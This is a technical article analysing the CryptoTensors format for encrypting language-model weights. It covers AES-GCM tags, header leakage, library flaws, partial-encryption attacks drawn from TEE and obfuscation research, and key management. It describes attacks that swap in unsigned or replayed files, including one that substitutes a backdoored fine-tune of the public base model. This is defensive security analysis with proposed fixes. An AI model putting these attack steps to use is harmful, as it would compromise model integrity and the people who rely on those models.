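In AES-GCM, the tag depends on a running calculation over the ciphertext. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the NIST standard for GCM, defines it as follows:

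Yᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Xᵢ) · H

Xᵢ is the i-th 16-byte block of input, H is a secret value computed from the key, and the dot is a special multiplication for 16-byte blocks. GCM encrypts the last Y to make the tag. The tag depends on every block, so a program that has read only part of the ciphertext cannot check it. GCM allows verification without decryption, so the program can skip decrypting the blocks it does not need, but it still has to read and process them all.

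One tensor in the timing tests by Zhu and colleagues has a shape of 151,936 × 1,024 and takes up 311 MB at two bytes per weight. If the whole tensor has a single tag, a program that needs one 2,048-byte row must process all 311 MB to verify it. If each 2 MiB chunk has its own tag, the program only has to process one of the 149 chunks.

Skipping the check would be dangerous for a fine-tuned model. Because of GCM's keystream, an attacker who knows the plaintext P of a slice can replace it with any P′ of the same length, without knowing the key:

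C′ = C ⊕ P ⊕ P′

P may come from the public base model, as with a reused IV. A program can detect the change by checking the tag, but it must do so before using the weights. Similarly, according to a comment in the source code of the password manager Bitwarden, a program reading an encrypted stream can trust output immediately if each chunk has its own tag, but must treat it as untrusted until the end if there is only a single final check.

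Chunked encryption helps less when a loader needs a non-contiguous slice of a tensor. Safetensors stores a matrix row by row, so a block of rows lies in a few neighbouring chunks, but a block of columns includes a small piece of every row and is spread across every chunk. Frameworks usually split some matrices by rows and others by columns. For those split by columns, either each GPU's loader has to decrypt the whole tensor, or one process has to decrypt it and distribute the pieces.

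With 2 MiB chunks and 16-byte tags, the extra tags add only about 460 KB to the 60 GB model. Splitting data this way is also common outside machine learning. Apache Iceberg, a format for large data tables, divides its encrypted files into equal-size blocks, each with its own IV.

The first version of the CryptoTensors format followed the paper and used one tag per tensor. The second, now the default, encrypts each tensor in 2 MiB chunks but still uses one data key per tensor. But version 0.2.3 of the package uses these chunks only to decrypt in parallel. It still decrypts a whole tensor when a program first accesses it, even if the program needs only one row.

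The new version also prevents the reordering that Tensorizer allows. It derives each chunk's IV by adding the chunk's index to a random starting value, as the encryption module of CryptoTensors specifies, and lists the tags in order in the signed header. A chunk in the wrong place fails authentication because its IV and tag don't match those for that position. The signed list also lets a program verify that a single chunk belongs to that version of the file. In IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft standard for encrypting files in blocks, the whole-file check requires all the tags, so it can't be used for partial reads.

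Anyone who has the data key can still alter the weights without invalidating the developer's signature, because it covers the tags but not the ciphertext. They can compute H, change most of a chunk, and then solve the equation above for one 16-byte block that restores the original tag. A licensed customer could therefore pass off altered weights as the developer's own, although each altered chunk would contain eight junk weights. Adding a cryptographic hash of each tensor's ciphertext to the signed header, and checking it on loading, would prevent this.

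### The 64 GiB limit

AES-GCM can encrypt at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits in one operation, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB (about 68.7 GB), because it numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter. If the counter wrapped around, the keystream would repeat, with the same result as reusing an IV.

The limit matters mainly for whole files. The 60 GB model just fits, but a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight and would need at least three separate encryptions. A 2 MiB chunk is far below the limit, and a single tensor would need more than 34 billion weights to reach it, which is more than the whole of Qwen3-32B.

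Chunking increases the number of encryptions under one key, which is also limited. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) gives the limit as 2³², about 4.3 billion, when IVs are random. The 60 GB model has fewer than 29,000 chunks, so a developer could encrypt it many thousands of times under the same key before reaching the limit.

### What a readable header gives away

Chunk and tensor encryption leave the header readable to anyone who has the file. Tensor names usually contain the layer number. For example, GPT-2's "h.10.ln_1.weight" belongs to the eleventh layer, because the numbering starts at zero. The shapes give the size of every matrix, and the number types show whether the developer has quantized the model. A LoRA adapter's header also shows which matrices the developer adapted and the inner dimension of B and A.

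Together these details often identify the base model. The first dimension of the 151,936 × 1,024 tensor is the size of the model's vocabulary, and the second is the width of its layers. A vocabulary of 151,936 points to the Qwen family, and a width of 1,024 to the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights. The number of tensors alone would not distinguish this model from the 1.7B model, since Zhu and colleagues count 311 in both. Full fine-tuning doesn't change the tensors' names or shapes, so an attacker can compare the header with those of public models to find a match. More than one may match, because developers often release several versions of a model with the same architecture.

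Unkeyed hashes can reveal more if a program computes them from the unencrypted weights and leaves them readable. An attacker can then hash each tensor of the base model and compare the hashes to see which tensors fine-tuning changed.

Leaving the header unencrypted is usually acceptable for a fine-tune of an open model, because the architecture is already public. The header can still reveal which base model was used, which helps an attacker who tries to extract training data through the model's answers. This information also has legitimate uses, such as letting the base model's creator notice that a company is selling a derivative without the credit its licence requires. A developer who trained a model from scratch has more to lose, because the header reveals the model's design.

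Renaming the tensors would hide little, since their shapes would still be visible, and it would break loaders that expect the usual names. Encrypting the whole file hides both names and shapes, but not the file's length. A fully fine-tuned model has the same amount of tensor data as its base model, so the two files differ in length only slightly, because of their headers. To hide the length, the developer has to pad the file or put it in an encrypted volume larger than the file.

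## The CryptoTensors format step by step

A CryptoTensors file is a Safetensors file in which ciphertext replaces some or all of the weights and the header has four extra entries. Zhu and colleagues, from Huawei and two Chinese universities, described the format in December 2025, and a public library implements it. The format hides the weights well from someone who can only read the file. It protects them less well against someone who can also change the file, partly because of its design and partly because of the library's implementation.

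### The four added fields

The new entries go into the header's `__metadata__` section.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `__crypto_keys__` | The format version, and references that tell a loader where to find the master key and the developer's public signing key |
| `__encryption__` | For each encrypted tensor, the wrapped data key and the IVs and authentication tags needed to decrypt it |
| `__policy__` | Two sets of conditions, one for the loader and one for the key broker |
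| `__signature__` | The developer's digital signature over the rest of the header |

In a file with a single encrypted tensor, the entries look like this. Lengths stand in for the random-looking values, and the line breaks are only for legibility:

```
__crypto_keys__: {"version":"1",
  "enc":{"kty":"oct","alg":"aes256gcm","kid":"hospital-key"},
  "sign":{"kty":"okp","alg":"ed25519","kid":"developer-key"}}
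__encryption__: {"model.embed_tokens.weight":{
  "wrapped_key":"(44 characters)",
  "key_iv":"(16 characters)", "key_tag":"(24 characters)",
  "iv":"(16 characters)", "tag":"(24 characters)"}}
__policy__: {"local":"package model\nallow = true",
  "remote":"package model\nallow = true"}
__signature__: (88 characters)
```

`__crypto_keys__` holds two key references and no secrets. The references use JSON Web Key (JWK), a standard notation for cryptographic keys. "enc" refers to the master key and "sign" to the signing key. Each reference gives the key type, the algorithm and a name, `kid`. An optional address, `jku`, can point to a local file, a web server or a key broker. The paper also allows `x5c`, a chain of certificates that links a public key to its owner.

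In `__encryption__`, `iv` and `tag` belong to the tensor's data, and `key_iv` and `key_tag` belong to the wrapped data key. The key has its own IV and tag because wrapping it is a second authenticated encryption. Tensors that the developer leaves unencrypted have no entry in `__encryption__`.

The policies are short programs in Rego, a language for access rules, and the ones in the example allow everything. The file stores the policies together with the key references, so a loader needs no separate database to find out how to open a model, a property Zhu and colleagues call self-containment.

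### Saving a model

The developer supplies a master key, a pair of signing keys, the policies and, if only part of the model needs protection, a list of tensors to encrypt. The software then writes the file in five steps:

1. For each tensor on the list, it draws a random data key and a random IV, and encrypts the tensor.
2. It encrypts the data key with the master key, using another random IV.
3. It assembles a temporary header with the tensors' names, number types, shapes and offsets, and the first three added fields.
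4. It signs this header with the developer's private key and adds the signature as the fourth field.
5. It writes the header's length, the header and the tensor data.

CryptoTensors stores the IVs and tags in the header, which makes the header longer than in an ordinary file. Every tensor keeps its usual offsets because they are counted from the start of the data.

Giving every tensor a fresh key also rules out the keystream attack on fine-tuned models, in which one tensor that matches the public base model exposes another. Even if two tensors had the same IV, their keys would still differ. Each save also uses new keys, so someone who collects two versions of a model cannot tell from the ciphertext which tensors the developer changed.

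A signature is valid only for an exact sequence of characters, but programs can write the same JSON object with its entries in different orders. CryptoTensors therefore sorts the metadata entries in the JSON header by name, and lists the tensors by their position in the file, both before signing the header and before checking its signature. It uses the Ed25519 algorithm, which produces a 64-byte signature.

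If none of the names on the list matches a tensor, for example because of a typing error, the library writes an ordinary, unencrypted and unsigned file and reports no error.

### What one tensor costs

Take the tensor of shape 151,936 × 1,024 from the paper's timing tests. At two bytes per number, it occupies 151,936 × 1,024 × 2 = 311,164,928 bytes, and its ciphertext occupies the same. The additional data consists of five short values in the header. JSON cannot hold raw binary data, so the software writes these values in Base64, which turns every three bytes into four letters, digits or symbols and pads the last group:

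| Value | Bytes | Base64 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped data key | 32 | 44 |
| IV for the data key | 12 | 16 |
| Tag for the data key | 16 | 24 |
| IV for the tensor | 12 | 16 |
| Tag for the tensor | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 88 | 124 |

The names of the five values and the JSON punctuation around them take another 86 characters. Many of these are backslashes, because the entry is JSON stored inside a text string and each inner quotation mark needs a backslash before it. The tensor's name, `model.embed_tokens.weight`, adds 25 characters, which brings the entry to 235 characters for a 311 MB tensor.

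Zhu and colleagues measured an average of about 0.25 KB per tensor. The total for the 399 tensors of Qwen3-8B was 98.77 KB, or roughly six millionths of the model's size. The arithmetic above gives nearly the same figure. The 399 entries, at 210 characters each plus their names, take up 99,036 bytes. Qwen publishes the model as five files, and the signature, policies and key references add about 420 bytes to each. This brings the total to about 101,100 bytes, or 98.8 KB at 1,024 bytes per KB.

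The overhead depends on the number of tensors and hardly at all on their size. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 311 tensors, and encryption adds 75.76 KB to the first and 76.16 KB to the second, although the second has nearly three times as many weights. The 0.4 KB difference matches what a second file would add, and Qwen splits the larger model into two files. Qwen3-32B, with 707 tensors, grows by 178.46 KB.

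These figures are for the format in the paper, which has one tag per tensor. The library's newer default gives each 2 MiB chunk its own tag, so the example tensor needs 149 tags. They take up 3,180 characters instead of 24, which increases the entry from 235 characters to about 3,400. Across all of Qwen3-8B, the extra tags add about 160 KB, which is still negligible. With 4 KiB chunks and the whole model in one file, however, the tags alone would take up about 85 MB, close to the 100 MB limit that Safetensors sets for a header.

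### Loading a model

In the paper, loading takes six steps:

1. The loader reads the header and looks for `__crypto_keys__`. If the field is missing, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
2. It uses the reference under "sign" to fetch the developer's public key.
3. It rebuilds the header without `__signature__` and checks the signature.
4. It evaluates the local policy, for which it may collect information about the machine, such as a device identifier.
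5. It obtains the master key. If a key broker holds the key, the loader sends the broker the header and the information about the machine. The broker checks the signature again and evaluates the remote policy before it replies.
6. When a program first asks for a tensor, the loader unwraps the data key, decrypts the tensor, checks its tag and keeps the result in memory. Later requests for the same tensor use the decrypted copy.

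The broker has to repeat the signature check because the remote policy arrives inside the file. Otherwise an unlicensed recipient could replace the policy with `allow = true` and then ask for the key.

### The released library

The library's latest version, 0.2.3, differs from the paper in several respects besides the chunks.

CryptoTensors supports AES-GCM with 128-bit or 256-bit keys and ChaCha20-Poly1305, another authenticated cipher, which suits processors without special instructions for AES. The paper's tests use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. ChaCha20-Poly1305 has the same key, IV and tag lengths as 256-bit AES-GCM, so choosing between these two does not affect the size of the header.

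The library derives each chunk's IV by adding the chunk's number to the last four bytes of the tensor's random IV. If the sum does not fit in four bytes, saving stops with an error instead of reusing an IV. This should happen about once in 29 million attempts for the example tensor, and saving again generates a new IV.

The library and the paper differ more in how they handle keys. The library gets keys from key providers, components that return a key when given its `kid` and `jku`. The CryptoTensors registry has providers for keys that a program registers directly, for key files and for the environment variable `CRYPTOTENSOR_KEYS`. It tries them in turn until one returns a key. The library has no built-in provider for web addresses or key brokers, although the paper describes both, and no field for certificate chains.

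A customer can reach a broker through a plug-in, which is a separately compiled provider. Before loading a plug-in, the library checks its signature against a list of public keys in the library's source code. The list has only one key, for a plug-in called `koalavault-vllm`. Rust programs can also register their own providers.

Any such provider receives only the `kid` and the `jku`. In the paper, the broker receives the whole header, which contains the remote policy and the signature. A broker behind the library's standard interface receives neither, so it has to get its conditions elsewhere. CryptoTensors never evaluates the remote policy itself, and it evaluates the local policy without any information about the machine.

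The order of the steps has changed too. The library now fetches the master key before it checks the signature and the local policy. A forged header or a policy that denies access still prevents the model from loading, but by then the customer's program already has the key.

After those checks, CryptoTensors unwraps all the data keys at once, leaving only the tensors to be decrypted later. It then erases its decoded copy of the master key from memory. However, the object representing the open file keeps a Base64 copy, so the master key stays in memory until the program closes the file.

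### Signing with someone else's key

Zhu and colleagues aim to protect both the secrecy and integrity of the weights. Suppose an attacker wants a hospital to run different weights. The attacker doesn't have the keys but can overwrite files in the repository from which the hospital downloads its model.

The loader finds the developer's public key through `__crypto_keys__`, a field in the file it is checking. If the loader followed any web address in that field, an attacker could replace the whole file with their own. They would encrypt their own weights with their own master key, sign the header with their own private key, and put the master key and the public key on a server they control. The signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the signer also controls the server.

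The loader needs an independent way to decide whose signatures to accept. A certificate chain could provide one if the loader accepted only chains that end at an authority it already trusts. A key broker could compare the signature with a public key that the developer registered earlier. This check protects the developer's master key, but an attacker who supplies their own weights doesn't need that key. The paper's loading procedure does not include a method for choosing which signers to trust.

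The library blocks the simplest form of the attack because it cannot fetch keys from the web without a plug-in. According to the CryptoTensors source code, it also never writes the public key into the header. If an attacker inserts one there, loading fails because the library cannot then fill the field with a provider's key. The attacker therefore has to sign with a key that one of the hospital's providers will return.

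The file provider, in builds that include it, can make that easy because it opens any absolute path given in the header and also accepts paths that start from the user's home directory. An attacker who can get a key file onto the hospital's disk at a predictable location, perhaps by adding it to the same download as the model, can write that path into the header.

A customer with several suppliers has another problem, because the library does not record which signer belongs to which model. If the hospital has registered the public keys of developers A and B, the library looks up whichever name the header contains. Developer B, or a thief with B's private key, could therefore sign a replacement for A's model, and the library would accept it.

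A program can prevent both attacks by passing the expected public key directly when it loads the file, because the library then ignores the reference in the header. The format's main appeal is that existing software can load encrypted files without changes, but that software will not pass a key unless someone modifies it.

The developer also has to be careful about which keys the customer receives. Loading needs only the public half of the signing key. An example in the library's documentation puts both halves in `CRYPTOTENSOR_KEYS`, which is fine on the developer's machine, but a customer who received the same text could sign anything in the developer's name.

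### Removing the encryption fields

An easier attack, which needs no signing key, is to train a backdoor into the public base model, save the result as ordinary Safetensors and replace the encrypted file with it. If the private model is a full fine-tune of the same base, the tensor names and shapes will match. The paper's loader finds no `__crypto_keys__`, treats the file as unencrypted and loads it without requiring a key or checking a signature.

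CryptoTensors does the same, except that it checks for `__encryption__`. If that field is present and one of the other three is missing, it reports an error, so the attacker only has to remove `__encryption__` as well. The attacker learns nothing about the private weights this way, but can choose which model the hospital runs.

Passing the expected public key offers no protection here. The library looks for `__encryption__` before it considers any keys the program has supplied, and if the field is missing, it performs no checks. A program can supply an encryption key and a signing key for loading, but the library has no setting that requires the file to be encrypted or signed.

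The gap exists because one loader can open both kinds of file, which is useful. The customer's program can close the gap by checking the header first and refusing any file without the four fields, which an existing library function returns. A strict mode in the library would be more reliable, because otherwise the developers of every serving framework would have to add the same check.

### Weights that no tag protects

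A developer can save time by encrypting only some tensors. The signature covers an unencrypted tensor's name, number type, shape and position, but not its contents, and the header contains no tag or hash for them. The library returns the tensor's bytes without checking them, so an attacker can overwrite them with any numbers of the same length and the signature remains valid. Zhu and colleagues write that the signature "ensures file integrity and authenticity", but it does this only for the header, not for the whole file.

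Storing a hash of each unencrypted tensor in the signed header would solve this. The hashes would reveal nothing new, because anyone can already read those tensors.

Encrypted tensors do have tags, but version 0.2.3 does not enforce them everywhere. The Rust function `tensor`, which reads a single tensor, returns an error if decryption fails. The functions `tensors` and `iter`, which go through all the tensors in a file, instead return the bytes as they are stored.

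If the file is damaged by accident, the program receives noise. But an attacker can overwrite the ciphertext with unencrypted weights of their own. Decryption then fails because the tag does not match, and the function returns the stored bytes, which are now the attacker's weights. The header's signature is still valid because the header has not changed, and the attacker needs no key. A small fix would be for the two functions to report an error, as `tensor` does. Until then, a program that relies on authentication should fetch tensors one by one.

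### Swapped tensors and old versions

Many tensors in a language model have the same shape, so an attacker might try to swap two of them. Swapping only the ciphertext fails because each tensor has its own data key and tags. If the attacker also swaps the two entries in `__encryption__`, the keys and tags match again, but the header no longer matches the developer's signature.

Only the signature ties each encrypted tensor to its name. Authenticated ciphers can also authenticate text that they do not encrypt, called associated data. If the library passed each tensor's name as associated data, a tensor would fail its check under any other name, no matter who had signed the header. CryptoTensors leaves the associated data empty for both tensors and wrapped data keys. An attacker who gets past the signature check, for example with another supplier's signing key, can therefore rearrange encrypted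 tensors, or insert tensors from any other file that uses the same master key, without knowing that key.

Replaying an old version is even easier. Suppose the developer discovers that a model reproduces passages from patients' records and releases a corrected one. An attacker who kept the old file can put it back in the repository. Its signature is still valid, and it will load as long as the hospital can obtain the old master key. The `version` in `__crypto_keys__` refers to the file format, not the model, and no field contains a release number or an expiry date.

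The developer can supply the missing information by putting a release number in the header's free-form notes, which are safe from tampering because the signature covers the whole header. The library does not interpret these notes, so the customer's program has to compare the number with one obtained from another source, such as the developer's website. Using a new master key for each release also works, provided everyone deletes the old key and the broker stops releasing it.

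An attacker can also replay just the header. The library's `rewrap` function encrypts the data keys with a new master key and signs the header again, without touching the tensors. This lets a developer prepare a copy of a 16 GB model for another customer, or replace a master key, by generating a few hundred kilobytes of new headers. But because the data keys and the ciphertext stay the same, the old header still matches the file. Anyone who saved it can put it back, which restores the old policy and the reference to the old master key. A developer who uses `rewrap` to tighten a local policy should therefore assume that anyone who can still get the old master key can still use the old policy.

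An attacker could also mix files from different releases of a large model, because each file has its own header and signature and nothing in the format connects the files to one another. For example, an attacker could combine three of the five Qwen3-8B files from the current release with two from an earlier one, and each would pass its check. The resulting model would probably perform poorly, although two releases that differ only by a little extra training might work together well enough for nobody to notice. To prevent this, the developer could publish a signed list of the files in each release, with a hash of every header. A customer who checked the list before loading would also catch a file without its encryption fields, since removing them changes the header.

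## Encrypting only some of the tensors

CryptoTensors lets developers choose which tensors to encrypt. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only a model's proprietary or fine-tuned components, which they expect to give strong confidentiality for little extra time. They measured the time but did not test the confidentiality. Research on models split between protected and unprotected hardware suggests that a developer who fine-tunes a public model has to encrypt every tensor that fine-tuning changed.

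### What partial encryption saves

Zhu and colleagues ran their test on Qwen3-8B, encrypting a random selection of its 399 tensors and enlarging the selection in steps. Encrypting 10% of the tensors added about 5% to the time taken to save the model. Encrypting all of them added 56% with PyTorch and 60% with NumPy, another Python library, so the added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of tensors encrypted. The extra peak memory grew in the same way, from 3% to 45%.

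A tenth of a model's tensors can hold much more or much less than a tenth of its weights. In Qwen3-8B, 145 of the 399 tensors are short normalisation vectors that together hold less than 0.01% of the weights, while the two largest tensors hold 15%. Two random selections of 40 tensors can therefore differ widely in how much data they cover.

The developer saves a model once per release, but the customer loads it every time the server starts. Nobody has timed the loading of partly encrypted files, but they should also load faster than fully encrypted ones, because in a related test, loading time rose gradually as a program read more tensors from a fully encrypted file.

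### Breaking a model and repairing it

The security argument rests on research into compressing models. Zhu and colleagues cite two papers, "AWQ" and "The Super Weight in Large Language Models", as evidence that a small fraction of the weights carries most of a model's predictive power. Hiding those weights should then be enough to make the model useless. (The experiment chose tensors at random, so it did not try this either.)

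Removing a few important weights plausibly breaks a model, but an attacker may still be able to repair it. Compression research studies what happens when weights are removed or lose precision, but a thief who steals part of a fine-tuned model can fill each gap with the corresponding weight from the public base model.

Suppose an encrypted weight is 0.80 in the base model and 0.81 after fine-tuning. Replacing it with zero gives an attacker an error of 0.81, while using the base model's value gives an error of only 0.01. A weight can therefore be essential to the model and still be easy to replace if fine-tuning barely changed it. The most important weights are not necessarily the ones that fine-tuning changed most.

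Write θ₀ for the base model's weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. The attacker's starting point is then

θ̂ = θ₀ for the encrypted tensors, θ₁ for all the others.

If the developer encrypts 10% of the tensors, the attacker still has the other 90% in their fine-tuned form. The tensors borrowed to replace the encrypted ones may not fit perfectly with the rest, but brief training on a few examples can improve the fit.

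### Filling the gaps from a public model

The best evidence on such repairs comes from research on trusted execution environments. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) explains that these environments are usually too slow and have too little memory to run an entire large language model, and that versions without these limits are not yet widely available. Many designers therefore keep part of the model in the trusted environment and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. To someone who can read the GPU's memory, the result looks much like a partly encrypted file.

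In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested five such designs on image classifiers. Their attacker knew the public model the private one was trained from, and could collect the private model's answers on a number of examples less than 1% the size of its training set. The attacker filled in the hidden parts with the corresponding parts of the public model, then trained the resulting model on those answers.

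None of the five designs worked well. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the attacker's copy was 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as a copy made with the whole model hidden. With nothing hidden, the ratio was also 4.28. One design hid a random 20% of the layers, which resembles the selection in the CryptoTensors experiment. Another had a ratio of 3.91 and hid the 1% of weights with the largest values, which is close to the idea of protecting only the most important weights.

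The results varied from case to case. For one small classifier, hiding a random 20% of the layers (and rescaling the others) cut the copy's accuracy from 77% to 38%, but a developer could not have predicted this without running the attack. Zhang and colleagues also found that, to match full protection, the designs would have to hide an average of 82% to 95% of the model's computation, depending on the design. With randomly chosen layers, they would have to hide all of it in 10 of the 12 cases.

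Protecting the training data required hiding less of the computation. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training set. Reducing this attack to guesswork required hiding between 17% and 68% of the computation on average, which is still more than the 10% that seemed to add little overhead in the CryptoTensors experiment.

These were small classifiers, and language models might behave differently. In *CoreGuard*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested four language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Two of these researchers, Qinfeng Li and Yier Jin, are also among the four who proposed CryptoTensors. The attacker in the *CoreGuard* tests had no public base model to copy from, but had a complete training set for the task the attacker wanted the stolen model to perform. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy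 in one case from each study: a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and LLaMA3-8B on GSM8k (school mathematics problems).

| Hidden from the attacker | ResNet18 (Zhang and colleagues) | LLaMA3-8B (Li, Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 53.1% |
| First layers | 93.9% (four layers) | 47.8% (one layer) |
| Last layer | 87.6% | 51.3% |
| Largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | – |
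| Random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 49.8% |
| Roughly the second half | – | 6.1% |
| Whole model | 19.9% | 4.1% |

So even without a base model, an attacker with enough data can make up for a missing fifth of a language model. Hiding about half of it stopped this attacker. This is encouraging for a developer who trained a model from scratch, but it probably does not apply to a fine-tune of LLaMA3, because the attacker could download the missing half.

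### Scrambling the exposed weights

Some designs scramble most of the weights before they are sent to the GPU and keep the secret needed to correct the results in protected hardware. These schemes are much weaker than AES, which leaves no usable pattern in the ciphertext, so attacks on them do not threaten an AES-encrypted tensor in a file. The attacks matter when a customer decrypts a file into hardware that is only partly protected, and they show how much a public base model helps an attacker.

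CoreGuard shuffles the rows of the weight matrices. If π is a secret shuffle, written as a matrix, the GPU receives πᵀW in place of W. The protected hardware shuffles the input x to match, and the two shuffles cancel:

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

Without the secret, the models scored 0% on every task. An attacker who retrained the shuffled model reached, on average, 1.17 times the accuracy of one who knew only the architecture, compared with 9.58 times for an unprotected model. Li, Luo and colleagues point out that the chance of guessing a shuffle of d rows is 1 in d!, and d is 4,096 in LLaMA3-8B. *TransLinkGuard* (2024), a related scheme with a separate shuffle for each layer, also reported security equal to hiding the whole model, with about a thirtieth of the overhead of other designs.

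But an attacker with the base model does not have to guess. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction in which an arrow points. Shuffling the columns moves the arrows around, and multiplying a column by a number changes only its length, so the attacker can compare directions with the public model to find out where each column belongs. With wᵢ for a private column, wᵢ⁰ for its public counterpart and c for any positive scaling factor:

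cos(c·wᵢ, wᵢ⁰) = cos(wᵢ, wᵢ⁰)

The attack returned more than 99% of the columns to their original positions. Against five scrambling schemes, including TransLinkGuard, it produced copies that were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those from an attack on a fully hidden model, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model. For example, a BERT model that judged whether film reviews were positive was 91.9% accurate. The copy recovered from TransLinkGuard was 91.7% accurate, compared with 55.3% when the whole model was hidden. Wang, Dong and colleagues did not test CoreGuard because they considered its scrambling identical to TransLinkGuard's. CoreGuard's good results therefore seem to depend on the attacker not having a base model, the situation its designers had in mind.

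The same paper proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each column before shuffling:

w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

This reduced the attack to 1.10 times the fully hidden level. Wang, Dong and colleagues also argued that undoing ArrowCloak amounts to solving Learning with Errors, which cryptographers believe is hard.

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak about a year after it appeared. ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same vector to every column, so an attacker who looks at all the columns together can estimate that vector's direction and remove it. The attack needs only the public model and the scrambled weights, with no queries or training data. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

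Liu and colleagues also found that the hardness argument for ArrowCloak goes in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors, but the original argument only rewrites ArrowCloak in a form that resembles Learning with Errors.

Using more secret vectors protects the model better but gives the protected hardware more work. With 512 of them in a BERT model, the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, but the copy agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs, which is no better than chance on a task with two possible answers.

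Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRO*, had meanwhile proposed masking the weights with a low-rank matrix (one built, like a LoRA update, from two thin matrices). They reported a delay of 1.49 times, compared with 112 times for running everything in protected hardware. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that LoRO, ArrowCloak and several other schemes are special cases of one formula:

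W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S changes a few scattered entries, L is a low-rank mask, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. A single attack on the general formula extracted accurate copies from the schemes the formula covers. The attack assumes, among other things, that a mask changing only a tiny fraction of the entries leaves almost every column close to its original direction, which is directly relevant to hiding only the most important weights.

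Zhou and colleagues offer a stronger scheme that also mixes the columns. It reduced their attack to the fully hidden level on average, but they tested it only against that attack, which they did not adapt to the new defence, and they do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. Given what happened to its predecessors, a developer should not rely on it yet. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

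### Encrypted adapters on an open base

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures they found to the usual practice of training the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. By then, private information has spread through all the weights. With their design, TEESlice, developers choose what to hide before training. They leave a public model unchanged, train small additional pieces on the private data, and hide all of those pieces.

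TEESlice reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy to 1.23 times what it would be with the whole model hidden, while running about 5% of the computation in protected hardware. The protected models lost 0.34% accuracy on average, excluding the smallest classifier, which improved because TEESlice gave it a larger public model to build on.

A LoRA adapter has the same structure, with the thin matrices B and A containing everything the developer added. If the developer encrypts the whole adapter file, a thief without the key can run only the base model, which was already free.

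An adapter also contains little data to encrypt. One with an inner dimension of 16 on all seven large matrices in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers has about 44 million weights and takes up 87 MB, roughly half a per cent of the full model. It has 504 tensors, more than the model itself, but the encryption data takes up only a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or about 126 KB in total. Encrypting these 87 MB hides every private weight, whereas encrypting a random tenth of a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B would cover about 1.6 GB on average and leave most of the private weights readable.

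The developer should encrypt both matrices of each pair. If A is readable, an attacker knows that every row of the update BA is a combination of A's 16 rows, and only has to find B. That halves the number of unknown weights and gives the attacker a good starting point for any retraining.

Encrypting only the adapter does not protect a private base model, so the developer has to encrypt the base as well. In the CoreGuard tests, hiding only the adapters was no better than hiding nothing, because the attacker wanted the base model's general abilities.

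Adapters are harder to protect while the model runs. According to *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a common defence is to keep all the adapters in a trusted execution environment, but this causes long delays because data has to pass back and forth between the environment and the rest of the machine. AegisGuard shields only the more sensitive adapters to reduce the delay. This again raises the question of what an attacker can do with the unshielded adapters.

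### Merging the adapter into the base

A developer who ships the merged matrix W′ = W + BA instead of an adapter spreads the private information over the whole matrix. Anyone with a readable copy of W′ can still subtract the public W to recover BA, apart from rounding errors, and then split it into two thin matrices that work as well as the originals. If a developer ships an encrypted adapter to one customer and an unencrypted merged model to another, the encryption no longer protects the adapter once the merged model leaks.

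Encrypting a merged model also takes more work. In the Qwen3-8B example, the adapter changes 252 of the 399 tensors, which hold 85% of the weights, so the developer has to encrypt 13.9 GB instead of the adapter's 87 MB. Leaving even one of the 252 tensors unencrypted exposes its full update.

The other 147 tensors are identical to those in the public model, so leaving them readable reveals no private weights, but it confirms which base model the developer used. An attacker could also overwrite these tensors unnoticed, as with any unencrypted tensor.

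Partial encryption saves the most when the developer adapts only a few kinds of matrix. If the adapter covers only the attention matrices that produce the "queries" and "values" in each layer, merging it changes 72 tensors, which hold 9% of Qwen3-8B's weights. Encrypting those 72 hides the entire update and takes about as much work as encrypting a random tenth of the model. The developer can compare the finished model with the base and encrypt every tensor that differs. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of them usually differ.

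## Key management and licence policies

Encrypting a model's weights lets a developer protect a small key instead of a large file. The weights of Qwen3-8B take up 16 GB, but the master key that unlocks them is 32 bytes. Zhu and colleagues write that a developer can safely distribute the encrypted file through public model hubs. Once the file is public, a dishonest employee can leak the model by sending the key in a text message, without copying 16 GB of weights, which someone might notice. The protection therefore depends on who holds the master key and what they can do with it.

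A developer can build the key into an application, give it to the customer in a file, or have a broker send it after a login. In all three cases the key ends up on a machine the customer controls. The developer can instead release the key only into protected hardware, where neither the customer nor the machine's operator can read it.

### A key inside the application

A phone app that runs a model offline has to contain both the encrypted model and the key. The developer can hide the key, for example by splitting it into pieces, but the app has to reassemble it to use the model. Anyone who has the app can run it under a debugger and watch it reassemble the key.

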